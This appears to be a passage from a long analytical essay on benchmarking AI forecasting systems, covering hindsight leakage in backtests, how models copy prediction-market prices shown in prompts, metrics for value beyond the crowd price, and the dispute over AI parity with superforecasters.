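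Selecting questions in a way that reveals their answers can reverse a ranking of forecasters. Suppose 10 of 100 companies will fail within a year, and a test asks whether each will survive. A forecaster who gives every company a 90% chance of survival has a Brier score of 0.09, and one who gives every company 100% has a worse score of 0.10. If the test includes only the 90 survivors, the first forecaster scores 0.01 and the second scores a perfect zero, so the test rewards ignoring the possibility of failure.

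### Forecast dates that depend on the outcome

Even the dates on which a model forecasts can reveal the answer. Halawi and colleagues had their system forecast each question on up to five dates. They considered spreading these dates between the question's opening and its resolution, which would have given every question all five, but saw that this would leak information.

One of their sample questions opened on 17 April 2023 and asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off by the end of the month, which it did on 20 April. If they had spread the five forecast dates between the question's opening and its resolution, all five would have fallen within three days of the opening. If the rocket had not launched, the dates would have extended to the end of April. A system tuned on many such questions could learn to answer yes when the forecast dates cluster soon after the opening.

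Halawi and colleagues instead chose forecast dates using the scheduled closing date. For a question scheduled to be open for T days, they placed forecast k at (T − 1)^(k/5) days after the opening and dropped any date after the resolution. The Starship question was scheduled to be open for 13 days, so its dates fell about 1.6, 2.7, 4.4, 7.3 and 12 days after the opening, and only the first two came before the launch. A model given a later date could have inferred that the rocket had not yet launched, but anyone forecasting on that date would have known that anyway. Across all questions, they kept 86% of the planned dates.

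### Choosing questions without hindsight

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the tester could verify any possible answer by the time of the test. This means selecting questions by whether their deadline has passed, not by whether they have resolved. On 1 July, a tester could use a question about whether the harbour will reopen by 30 June, because its answer would be known either way. The tester could not yet use the question with the December deadline, even though the harbour has already reopened.

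This rule excludes long-range questions. If a model's training text ends in June and the backtest takes place in December, no deadline can be more than six months after the cutoff, and this window shrinks as cutoffs move closer to release dates. Researchers also often remove unpopular questions to get rid of trivial ones, such as "Will I lift weights today?" on Manifold, but Paleka and colleagues found that this removes many sound questions too, particularly short-range ones. In the second half of 2024, Manifold users resolved between 1,000 and 6,000 questions a month, and more than half had fewer than 12 forecasters.

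In questions about numbers, the threshold can also reveal the answer. A writer who knows that the harbour handled 41,512 containers in July might ask whether it will handle more than 41,500, which reveals roughly what happened. Setting the threshold by a fixed rule based on earlier data, such as always using the previous month's figure, prevents this. FABench's generator uses such rules for economic statistics and company earnings. It takes its companies from lists published before the as-of date, which also guards against survivorship bias.

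Such rules reduce the variety of questions, because they work best for figures that someone publishes regularly. Elections, court rulings and product launches don't fit a template as easily. ForecastBench uses templates, and 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in a breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce come from a single database of armed conflicts.

For events like these, the question writer should not know the outcome, and the simplest way to ensure this is to write the questions before the events. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than on Metaculus. Automation therefore lets researchers write many varied questions without hindsight, but they still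 have to wait for the answers.

Someone who writes questions after the events needs the same protection from memorised outcomes and later news as the forecaster. FABench's first round of question writing covered geopolitics, sports, culture, health and weather. The agents writing the questions searched the open web, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes were visible for some questions. In the second round, they limited the agents to sources from before the as-of date.

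### Early scores in live tests

A live test keeps outcomes from the forecaster, but its first scores can still mislead because they cover only the questions that resolved quickly. In Halawi and colleagues' data, questions were scheduled to stay open for about 70 days on average but resolved after about 42.

Suppose a live test has 100 questions about whether various events will happen within a year, each with a 30% chance spread evenly over the year. After three months, seven or eight events have happened, and every resolved question is a yes. On these questions, a forecaster who always said 60% has a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), while one who gave the correct 30% scores 0.49. If 30 events have happened by the end of the year, the first forecaster's score has worsened to 0.30 and the second's has improved to 0.21. The early leaderboard ranked the two in the wrong order even though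 no outcome had leaked.

This distortion doesn't arise with questions that resolve on a fixed date whatever the outcome, such as whether a share price will be higher in 30 days. For questions that can resolve early, ForecastBench reduces it by waiting 50 days and scoring open questions provisionally.

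## Crowd prices shown to the model, and how closely it copies them

A system that follows the market price, as one did in the harbour example, can score well even in a live test. Judging how well such a system forecasts requires knowing whether it could see the price and how much it relied on it.

### How a price reaches the model

Many tests put the crowd price in the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that takes its questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. It gives every model the same recent news, along with the latest contract prices and trading volumes. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes an automated trader that also gives its language model current market data with each question. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the debates of the US Federal Reserve's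 rate-setting committee and supplies the simulation with figures from FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities of a rate change.

A model that can search may find the crowd price on the market's page. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger warn in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that more capable models could do this without being told to. In a backtest, the page may also leak the outcome by showing the final result or a price from after the as-of date.

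News stories also quote odds. The Fortune story *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reported Kalshi odds of 99% that the Federal Reserve would leave rates unchanged. A model that read this story would have the price without visiting Kalshi. This is only one article, so it doesn't show how often models get prices this way.

A model without search may still have learned an old price from its training text. Douven recorded the last Manifold price before each model's training cutoff, which is roughly the newest price the model could have learned. Douven did this to compare the models fairly with the crowd, so the study does not show whether any model remembered such prices. In some markets nobody had bet before the cutoff, so there was no crowd price to remember. For those markets, Douven used the creator's opening probability, which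 is 50% by default.

Under ForecastBench's original rules, a model's score could include a crowd price that the model was not shown. When a model gave no answer to a market question, Karger and colleagues entered the crowd forecast from the due date. They accepted that some would find this too generous, but they did not want teams to gain an advantage by copying prices from the market websites. The top models answered every question, so the rule did not affect them.

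### What blocking market websites leaves open

Testers who want a forecast made without the crowd price can leave the price out of the prompt and block market websites in the search tool. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) blocked the sites of the largest public prediction markets. Such a list does not cover smaller markets, news stories that quote the odds, or FedWatch, which belongs to a futures exchange. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) withheld Kalshi prices from ten models to keep them from anchoring on the market, but the only limit it describes on the models' searches is a date filter.

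Results from both studies suggest that the models seldom repeated a current price. In a live test in August 2025, Alur and colleagues compared 1,750 forecasts with the prices of markets that were still open. The average squared difference was 0.0522, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 23 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues collected the models' last forecasts when 99% of each market's life had passed. By then the price is usually very accurate, yet all ten models had Brier scores between 1.7 and 2.7 times the market's, even with search. A model that regularly found the latest price and repeated it would have roughly matched the market. Across all five forecast dates, the correlation between the size of a model's errors and the market's was only 0.19 to 0.41, compared with 1 for pure copying. The models could still have occasionally used a price they found, or adjusted an old one.

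### ForecastBench's freeze value

ForecastBench deliberately provides a freeze value with each market question, the crowd price from ten days before forecasts are due. Questions generated from data series also have freeze values, but these are ordinary facts, such as a chess player's current rating.

Whether a model is given the crowd price depends on the leaderboard. The baseline board ranks models run without crowd forecasts, search or other aids. On the tournament board, the organisers include the freeze value in the prompt for their own runs. Outside teams receive it with the questions and may add search, further training or combinations of several models. A preliminary board covers only the data-series questions. The Forecasting Research Institute relied on the tournament board when it announced in July 2026 that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters.

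The price in the prompt, called the freeze value, is already out of date when forecasters submit. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis with public code, Dominus (2026) compared it with the price on the due date for 3,175 resolved questions. The freeze value had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the due-date price had 0.0767. A system that looks up the current price can therefore beat one that copies the freeze value, even if it is no better at forecasting. Dominus also reports that the Institute plans to retire the baseline board, the one that shows how models do on market questions when they aren't given a price.

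### How closely models follow the price

Bastani and colleagues examined the copying of market prices because GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, still led on the tournament board's market questions that autumn, ahead of several newer models. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

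The exact matches and the tiny median distance make it hard to doubt that GPT-4.5 copied the market price. The correlation alone would not show that it submitted the price unchanged, because a forecaster who multiplied every price by 0.8 and added 0.1 would have a correlation of 1 with the market but would match it only at 50%.

When models copy the crowd price, a benchmark measures progress poorly, because a better model scores about the same as a worse one. The best scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year on the tournament board and by 0.036 on the baseline board. Part of this difference may arise because models on the baseline board, which don't see the price, start from worse scores and have more room to improve.

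Dominus looked for the same pattern in 531 sets of forecasts, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. In 77 sets, the forecasts' correlation with the market price was above 0.95, and in nine it was above 0.99. Dominus also counted how often forecasts fell within half a percentage point of the market price. Among the 30 highest-ranked entries, the rate was 67% for an anonymous submission called red-lizard, 58% for one called blue-turtle, and above 40% for at least four others.

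These rates need a baseline, because some forecasts would match the market price without copying. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. One of them is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. If the market gives 1%, an independent forecaster could easily give 1% too. Coincidence alone is unlikely to produce a match rate of 67%, but the rate due to copying could be well below that.

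On Prophet Arena, where every prompt includes the price, most models' forecasts also stay near it. GPT-5 and Grok 4 follow it closely, while Llama 4 Scout rarely forecasts close to 100% even when the price is that high. Yang and colleagues interpret the gaps as caution. However, their comparison covers only markets that resolved yes, where a general lean towards "no" would produce the same gaps.

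### Forecasts with and without the price

The best evidence that the crowd price affects a forecast comes from asking the same model the same question with and without the price. ForecastBench does this with its own models. Dominus found 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts in 30 such runs. Showing the price improved the score in 29 of the 30, by a median of 15.66 Brier Index points. The median score rose from 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%, to 68.1. On the ordinary Brier scale, this is a drop from roughly 0.235 to 0.102.

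The models had no access to news in these runs, so without the price they could rely only on their training text. Even with the price, they scored below the 70.93 that Dominus calculates for submitting it unchanged, so on average their changes to the price made the forecasts worse.

The same effect shaped ForecastBench's first rankings in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.138 on data-series questions whether or not it had the freeze values. On market questions it scored 0.107 with them and 0.133 without. The price therefore accounted for the whole difference between its overall scores, which were 0.122 with freeze values and 0.136 without. The ten best entries on the full question set all had the freeze values.

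Alur and colleagues used 76 market questions from ForecastBench and varied whether the model was shown the crowd price and whether it could search. The search tool could not open the largest prediction markets' websites, so a model that wasn't shown the price was unlikely to find it there. The table gives Brier scores.

| | Price withheld | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
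| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the model again did worse than the price, even when the prompt included it. With search, it did better than the price, even when the prompt left it out. This was a backtest, so later news may have helped the versions with search, although the developers' checks suggest that it helped little. Showing the price improved the score by 0.013 without search and 0.010 with it, far less than in ForecastBench's paired runs. Without search or the price, the model already scored 0.116, much better than in those runs, so it had less to gain.

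Showing a model what other forecasters think can also make it less accurate. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) had models forecast company earnings with and without the consensus of professional analysts. With the consensus, the share of forecasts that fell within the range of the analysts' forecasts rose from 41.1% to 59.5%, but the models' forecasts were further from the companies' reported earnings. The models adjusted the consensus based on their reading of the company's filings rather than just repeating it, and the adjustments differed widely between models.

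How the prompt presents the price also seems to matter. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on which words executives will say in earnings calls. Models gave better-calibrated forecasts when the prompt asked them to treat the market probability as a baseline to evaluate. These markets are narrow, so the result may not carry over to elections or wars.

### How a visible price hides differences

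Suppose a system would forecast f from its own evidence but gives the crowd price c a weight λ between 0 and 1. Its forecast is then

P = λc + (1 − λ)f.

If two systems give the crowd price the same weight λ, the difference between their forecasts is multiplied by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.9, a disagreement of 30 percentage points shrinks to 3.

In the harbour example, a model might forecast 0.30 without search and 0.60 after reading the news. The harbour reopens, so the Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.16, and search improves the score by 0.33. If the model also sees the crowd price of 0.85 and gives it a weight of 0.9, the forecasts become 0.795 and 0.825, the scores become 0.042 and 0.031, and search appears to improve the score by only 0.011. The news is as informative as before, but the model's own estimate, which the news changes, now has a weight of only 0.1. Giving the price this much weight also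 makes a weak model look nearly as good as a strong one.

Prophet Arena provides some evidence of this. In it, Yang and colleagues tested models on 100 events, giving them news and prices, only one of the two, or neither. Models with prices alone did only slightly worse on average than models with both, though adding news made the scores vary less. Karger and colleagues had found in 2024 that adding news did not improve forecasts. Alur and colleagues attribute such findings partly to the models seeing prices and partly to simple search methods that did not let the models ask follow-up questions.

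Their own experiment supports this explanation less than they suggest. Search improved the score by 0.031 when the price was hidden and by 0.028 when it was visible, so it kept nearly all of its value. They conclude that the price strongly reduces the effect of search because showing the price closes about 42% of the gap between the model without search and the model with it, but this means only that the price can replace part of what search finds. A visible price probably hides the effect of search most in models that mainly repeat the price, and much less in a system that continues to weigh its own evidence.

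Relying on the score is riskiest when predicting how a model will do on questions that have no market. For example, a company that wants to know whether its supplier will deliver on time usually has no market price to show the model. Two systems with similar scores on market questions could perform very differently on a question like this.

### Federal Reserve decisions

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system with the market and with superforecasters on Federal Reserve rate decisions. The backtest covered decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep the model from using outcomes learned in training. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the system only matched the market. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in how such comparisons turn out.

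The system's explanations suggest why it did about as well as the market. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it named FedWatch and Polymarket as its anchors. A system that starts from the market's probability and changes it little should do about as well as the market, so the result is poor evidence that the system can predict interest rates independently. A model's written reasoning can omit what really drove a forecast, but reliance on the sources cited here would explain the result.

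The test is also small. The Federal Reserve normally holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the period included only about fourteen, and the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for any of the three.

Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It cites September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. Good Judgment's more general argument is stronger. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards no further rate rises, and a system that copied the market would have been wrong with it, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right.

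### What a match with the price can prove

A model's forecast may be close to the market price because the model copied the number in its prompt, looked up a newer one, or read the same news as the traders and reached the same conclusion. For the outside entries on ForecastBench, the forecasts alone don't show which of these happened, and the teams do not publish their prompts. Dominus therefore claims only that the forecasts resemble a price.

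An exact match at 1% is weak evidence of copying, but repeated exact matches at figures such as 37% are difficult to explain any other way. The ten-day delay can also help identify the source of a match. If important news has moved the market since the freeze date and a forecast still equals the old price, the forecast probably came from the prompt. A forecast that equals the new price could come from the market's page or from the news itself.

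A forecast can differ from the crowd price and still depend on it. A model that sees a price of 0.85 and answers 0.78 only because it tends to give cautious forecasts has used no other evidence. To find out whether the price influenced a forecast, a tester has to change or remove the price and keep everything else the same, as ForecastBench does in its paired runs. Those runs cover the organisers' own models, so they can't establish how the leading outside systems work.

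Human forecasters saw prices too. ForecastBench's question set for its 2024 human survey included the freeze value for all 90 market questions, and the superforecasters used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another described moving their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd. They worked over nine days and could consult websites, so they may also have seen newer prices. Their score on market questions measures how well they forecast when they can see a price, as the tournament systems' scores do. Hiding the price from only the AI systems would put them at a disadvantage, so a comparison of unaided forecasting would have to hide it from the humans too.

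## What a forecast adds beyond the crowd price

In the harbour example, a forecast of 85% gets the same Brier score whether the system worked it out from the repair reports or copied the market price, because the score depends only on the forecast and the outcome. Someone who already knows the price learns nothing from a copied forecast, even if it scores well.

Beating a simple baseline doesn't show that a forecast adds anything to the crowd price. The Claude models that Li, Li and Cong tested without search scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better) on Polymarket questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 on. A constant forecast equal to the overall share of yes outcomes would have scored about 0.216. The models must have drawn some information from the individual questions, but Polymarket's traders may have known all of it, and the study did not compare the models' forecasts with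 Polymarket's prices.

### Measuring the contribution

Write f for the forecast, c for the crowd price and o for the outcome. The simplest comparison is the difference between the two Brier scores, often called the edge:

edge = average of (c − o)² − average of (f − o)².

A positive edge means the forecaster beat the price. If all the forecasters answer the same questions, ranking them by edge gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. Edge is the average of (c − o)² minus the Brier score, and that average is the same for everyone.

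*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In the July 2024 round, the price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 combinations of model and prompt. The entry with the best edge was a version of GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, and 14 of the top 15 entries had been given the price. The ranking by edge mostly rewarded staying close to the market rather than independent insight.

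Another approach is to mix the forecast with the price and see how much weight it earns. The mixture is

P = (1 − k)c + kf,

where k is the weight between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest Brier score. Let B_c and B_f be the Brier scores of the price and the forecast, and let D be the average of (f − c)², which measures how much they disagree. Expanding the squares gives

k = 1/2 + (B_c − B_f)/(2D),

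cut off at 0 and 1. A forecaster as accurate as the price gets half the weight. A less accurate one still gets some, provided its Brier score is worse by less than D. For example, if the price scores 0.11, the forecast 0.13 and D is 0.04, then k is 0.25 and the mixture scores 0.1075. The forecast improves on the price even though it is worse by itself, because their errors partly cancel.

The weight k is hard to estimate for a system that stays close to the price. D in the formula is then tiny, so a small change in either score can move k from 0 to 1. If the system copies the price exactly, k is undefined. Vaticinus Research estimated a similar weight, based on log-odds, on random halves of each round's questions. Rankings by this weight had an average correlation of only 0.22 between the two halves, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

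The gain in log-likelihood avoids this instability. The researcher fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the forecast. With N questions, the gain is

ΔLL = (1/N) × [LL(price and forecast) − LL(price)],

where LL is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened. The unit is the nat. If adding the forecast raises the harbour's probability from 0.85 to 0.90 and the harbour reopens, the gain on that question is ln(0.90/0.85), or about 0.057 nats. An average gain of 0.09 nats multiplies the probability of the actual outcome by about 1.09 on a typical question. A copier gains nothing, because its forecast gives the second model no new information.

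Even a useless forecast appears to help slightly when the researcher fits and scores the models on the same questions. The expected size of this spurious gain is 1/(2N) nats for N questions, or 0.002 with 250 questions and 0.018 with 28, so Vaticinus Research subtracts it. Rankings from two halves of the questions had a correlation of only 0.09, so the corrected gain is still too noisy to rank individual systems and is useful only for averages over large groups.

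A positive contribution doesn't prove good judgement. For example, markets tend to overprice very unlikely events, so a forecaster could contribute by lowering all such prices without knowing anything about the events. Leaked outcomes are an even bigger problem in a backtest. The price doesn't reflect them, so a system that finds the result through search will seem to contribute a great deal.

### The score for copying the price

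ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard already uses the edge. For market questions, it compares each forecast with the crowd price on the due date, then converts the average edge into a Brier Index:

market score = 100 × (1 − √(C − edge)).

C is the average squared error of the due-date price over the whole pool of questions, and it was 0.076935 on 11 August 2026. Dominus, who gives no affiliation or commercial interest, used the scoring rule to calculate what a forecaster would score by copying the due-date price. The forecaster would have an edge of zero and a score of 100 × (1 − √0.076935) = 72.26.

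The freeze value, the older price in the prompts, had a Brier score 0.007594 worse on the questions for which Dominus had both prices. Copying it therefore scores

100 × (1 − √(0.076935 + 0.007594)) = 70.93.

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than 70.93 and 239 no better than 72.26. Dominus treats 70.93 as the score for adding nothing to the crowd price, because no participant was shown the due-date price. That threshold is right for a model that has only its prompt. A system with search can look up the latest price on the day it submits, so 72.26 is the safer threshold for the outside entries.

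Both thresholds change as questions resolve. C rose by 37% between April and August 2026 because the market's errors were larger on the newly resolved questions. The score for copying the due-date price fell from 76.31 to 72.26. The superforecasters' published score also fell, from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* stressed how far the best AI system, at 75.8, trailed the superforecasters. That system also scored slightly lower than the due-date price.

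### Testing 527 entries against the price

A score above the threshold may be luck, so Dominus tested all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. For each entry, Dominus redrew the questions at random 2,000 times and recalculated the average edge to see how much it varied. Even if no entry had a real edge, about 13 would have a 95% interval entirely above zero by chance, so Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged entries to 5%.

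After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. The other 85 did not differ significantly from the price. Without the correction, two entries would have beaten the price. The AI system from the company Cassi had an edge of 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the median superforecaster forecast had an edge of 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354).

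Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi don't need the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024, but less so for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out for its high score on largely the same questions.

The 442 figure also makes the entries look worse than they were. Dominus says the test compares entries with the price that forecasters were shown, but ForecastBench measures the edge against the due-date price, which is more accurate. A model that exactly copied the price in its prompt would have an edge of about −0.0076 and, with enough questions, would count as significantly worse. The 527 entries probably also include the organisers' own runs in which the model saw no price.

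A forecast that scores worse than the price can still add information to it, as the formula for k shows. The test is strong evidence that very few of these entries could replace the market, but determining whether they could improve on it when combined with it requires the weight or the log-likelihood gain.

### Why the price must come from the same moment

Suppose the harbour's market price was 0.70 on 21 April and 0.85 on 1 May. A system that copies the 1 May price beats the April price by 0.30² − 0.15² = 0.0675 in squared error, though it adds nothing to the crowd's forecast. Comparing the system with the price from 10 June, two days before the reopening, would instead penalise it for lacking news that came out after 1 May. The comparison is fair only if the price and the forecast could reflect the same information.

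Comparing a model with a market price that reflects later news can make the model look much worse. On Douven's 208 Manifold questions, the closing price had a Brier score of 0.098 (lower is better). GPT-5.2, which had no search, scored 0.338, about 3.4 times as high. But its training data ended in September 2024, when the market price scored 0.204. The model's score was about 1.7 times that, so the market's later news roughly doubled the ratio.

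Each of the 15 models still did worse than the market price at its own cutoff, by factors of 1.6 to 2.6, even though memorised answers may have helped some of them. So the market has an advantage even when both forecasts date from the same moment, at least over models without search.

### Models and superforecasters in the same round

Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, measured the log-likelihood gain for models that ForecastBench's organisers ran themselves. It used 370,972 resolved forecasts from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, covering models from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series. After the correction, the models added an average of 0.0012 nats beyond the price. Newer models added no more than older ones, and the trend was slightly downward.

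Superforecasters added far more in July 2024, the only round for which ForecastBench has released their forecasts. The 23 who answered at least 20 market questions added an average of 0.091 nats. Vaticinus Research notes that this is about 75 times the models' figure, but the ratio means little because the models' figure is so close to zero.

Comparing superforecasters and models on the same questions is more informative. On the 56 market questions that the superforecasters answered, their forecasts added 0.084 nats beyond the crowd price, while the models' forecasts added −0.003. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so the human advantage could range from negligible to very large.

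The date of the price probably favoured the superforecasters too. Vaticinus Research seems to have used the freeze value, which was ten days old by the due date. The superforecasters could read the news and look up newer prices. The models had none of the research tools that outside teams use, although some of their prompts included news articles.

Dominus's figures for the same round give an idea of how much this matters.

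| Price used | Questions | Superforecaster median | Price | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaticinus Research's fixed snapshot | 56 | 0.087 | 0.131 | 0.044 |
| Due-date price, from Dominus | 57 | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.017 |

Adding a question can't reduce the total squared error, so the extra question cannot explain the lower error of the due-date price. If the two analyses otherwise used the same questions and outcomes, more than half of the superforecasters' advantage over the older price came from having newer information. They still beat the newer price, but the margin is uncertain with so few questions. Some of their remaining advantage could come from correcting known biases in market prices. Vaticinus Research tried to separate this from private insight but found that it had too little data.

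The result for the models is better supported because it comes from many rounds of live tests. In a separate check on the July 2024 round, Vaticinus Research fitted the statistical models on half of the questions and scored them on the rest, and the result was −0.001 nats. Adding the crowd price to a model's prompt improved its Brier score but left its contribution beyond the price near zero, as would happen if the model copied the price.

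But this result comes from models working mainly from their training text, which are unlikely to know much that traders don't. Systems from outside teams, which often use search and other tools, added 0.0040 nats on average, but that lead disappears without their best round.

### A system with search

The AIA Forecaster provides a better test of whether research can add information beyond the market price. Bridgewater's staff both built and evaluated the system, and the firm would profit from knowing things the market doesn't. Alur and colleagues mixed the system's forecasts with market prices on two sets of questions. The table gives Brier scores, with 95% intervals for the mixing weight.

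| Test | AIA Forecaster | Price | Weight on AIA Forecaster | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 ForecastBench questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |
| 1,610 questions from liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |

On the ForecastBench questions, the system's forecasts were more accurate than the crowd price, and mixing in more of the price did not improve them. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to their forecasts, but the system had seen the price before forecasting, so its forecasts already included whatever it had taken from the market. The system also beat the market when the developers withheld the price, but that test had only 76 questions, so the advantage is uncertain, as the wide interval for the weight suggests.

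The other set is larger and harder. It covers politics, economics and technology, and includes only markets with at least 5,000 contracts traded. The system scored 0.015 worse than the price, but a weighted mix of the two scored about 0.005 better than the price alone. For each question, the developers fitted the weight on the other questions, so it was not tuned to that question's answer. The reported scores imply that the forecasts and prices typically differed by about 21 percentage points, which is enough for a less accurate forecaster to improve the mix.

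The 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, each used at five dates, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,610 separate markets would. The backtest also allowed search and used the same question set on which leaks had spoiled the results of gpt-oss-120b. The developers audited the main system on ForecastBench questions instead of this set.

The formula for k gives a rough idea of how much leakage would explain the result. If leaks had improved the system's Brier score by 0.01, they would account for over half of the benefit from mixing. They would need to have improved it by nearly 0.03 to account for all of the benefit, assuming that the system would have disagreed with the market just as often without them. That is far more than the audit on ForecastBench would suggest. The system therefore probably added something to these prices, though perhaps less than 0.005.

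In the developers' live test of August 2025, the system forecast 64 markets that closed within days, without being given the prices. It scored 0.100, and the market scored 0.111. The sample is too small to show which was more accurate, and Alur and colleagues did not report a score for a mixture of the two forecasts.

These results are compatible with Vaticinus Research's. A model that cannot research the question adds almost nothing to the crowd price, while a system that searches repeatedly and averages many forecasts may add a little. The evidence for the searching system is weaker because most of it comes from backtests.

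### Where the market is unsure

A forecast can add to the crowd price on some questions even if an average over all questions doesn't show it. Lee and colleagues compared ten models' forecasts with the Kalshi price at the same moment, on 150 markets at five points in each market's life. The models made their forecasts with web search but without the prices. One of the three authors works at Automorphic Labs and the other two are at universities, and the paper mentions no commercial interest. The last column of the table compares the Brier score of Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the ten overall, with the market's.

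| Market price | Forecasts per model | Models that beat the price | Claude Opus 4.5's score against the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 129 | 7 of 10 | 30% lower |
| 30% to 40% or 60% to 70% | 100 | 2 of 10 | 7% lower |
| 10% to 30% or 70% to 90% | 267 | 0 of 10 | 19% higher |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 254 | 0 of 10 | 69% higher |

When the price is near 50%, the market's Brier score is close to 0.25 whatever happens, and a forecaster can beat it by leaning slightly in the right direction. When the price is 97%, the event usually happens, and a cautious forecast of 85% then scores much worse than the market. The same pattern appeared when Claude differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points. Claude beat the market in 81% of the 68 cases in which the price was near 50%, but in only 20% of the 81 cases in which the market was nearly certain.

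Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some of the seven wins are tiny, such as Grok 4.1's score, which was only 0.2% better than the market's. The backtest also relied on a date filter to keep out later articles, and a leaked article helps most when the market is unsure. But search leaks can't explain every success. Without search, GPT-5.2 scored 12.5% better than the prices just after the markets opened, compared with only 8.5% better with search.

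ForecastBench's live data support the same conclusion. Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50% and found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. Their performance relative to the market differed by 0.035 Brier points between the closest and farthest groups, twice the superforecasters' edge. Prices are near 0% or 100% on half of ForecastBench's market questions, so the same systems might add more beyond the market price on a benchmark with more uncertain questions.

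### The dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 claim of parity with superforecasters on several AI systems, the best of which was Cassi's. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. That probability was 15% and 16% for two entries from xAI and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. These data are insufficient to establish a difference in accuracy, but one may still exist.

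Cassi's system had also moved above the superforecasters on market questions, which the Institute considers in some ways a better test of human-like forecasting. But the Institute warned that the intervals overlapped substantially, that rankings could change as more questions resolved, and that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

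Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected eight days later that AI systems were being compared with a human baseline frozen in July 2024. It also objected that the Institute had collected that baseline from superforecasters who worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. In its April article, Good Judgment put the average at around eight forecasters per question, compared with at least 16 in even its most basic work for clients. These are good reasons to think the baseline understates what superforecasters can do, although Good Judgment does not estimate by how much.

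The age of the baseline matters less directly, since a forecast from 2024 does not become less accurate once its question has resolved. But the superforecasters and Cassi answered different questions, so they are compared by how much each beat the market. The superforecasters beat the prices of 2024 by 0.017, and Cassi beat the prices on its own, later questions by 0.022. The same skill produces a smaller margin when traders are more accurate, so the comparison is unfair to the AI if traders have improved since 2024 and unfair to the humans if they have become less accurate.

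Dominus checked whether the mix of near-certain and uncertain questions made the comparison unfair, and found that it changed the superforecasters' edge by only 0.0006. That check can't detect a change in the traders themselves. In any case, the two edges differ by 0.005, while the interval around each is about 0.035 wide, so the market questions don't show which forecaster is better.

The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still relied on the July announcement to claim in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI matches top humans on ForecastBench. In the latest published market scores that Dominus analysed, from 10 August, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Cassi had first taken the lead on 29 June.

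Metaculus already has newer human forecasts, from its contests between Pros and bots. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the gap had almost closed in the spring contest, and it was smaller still in the summer. In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as reporting that the Pros had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin", a description that is now out of date.

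According to Wilson, four of the ten human Pros finished above every individual bot that summer, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

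## Backtests built on frozen archives and screened search

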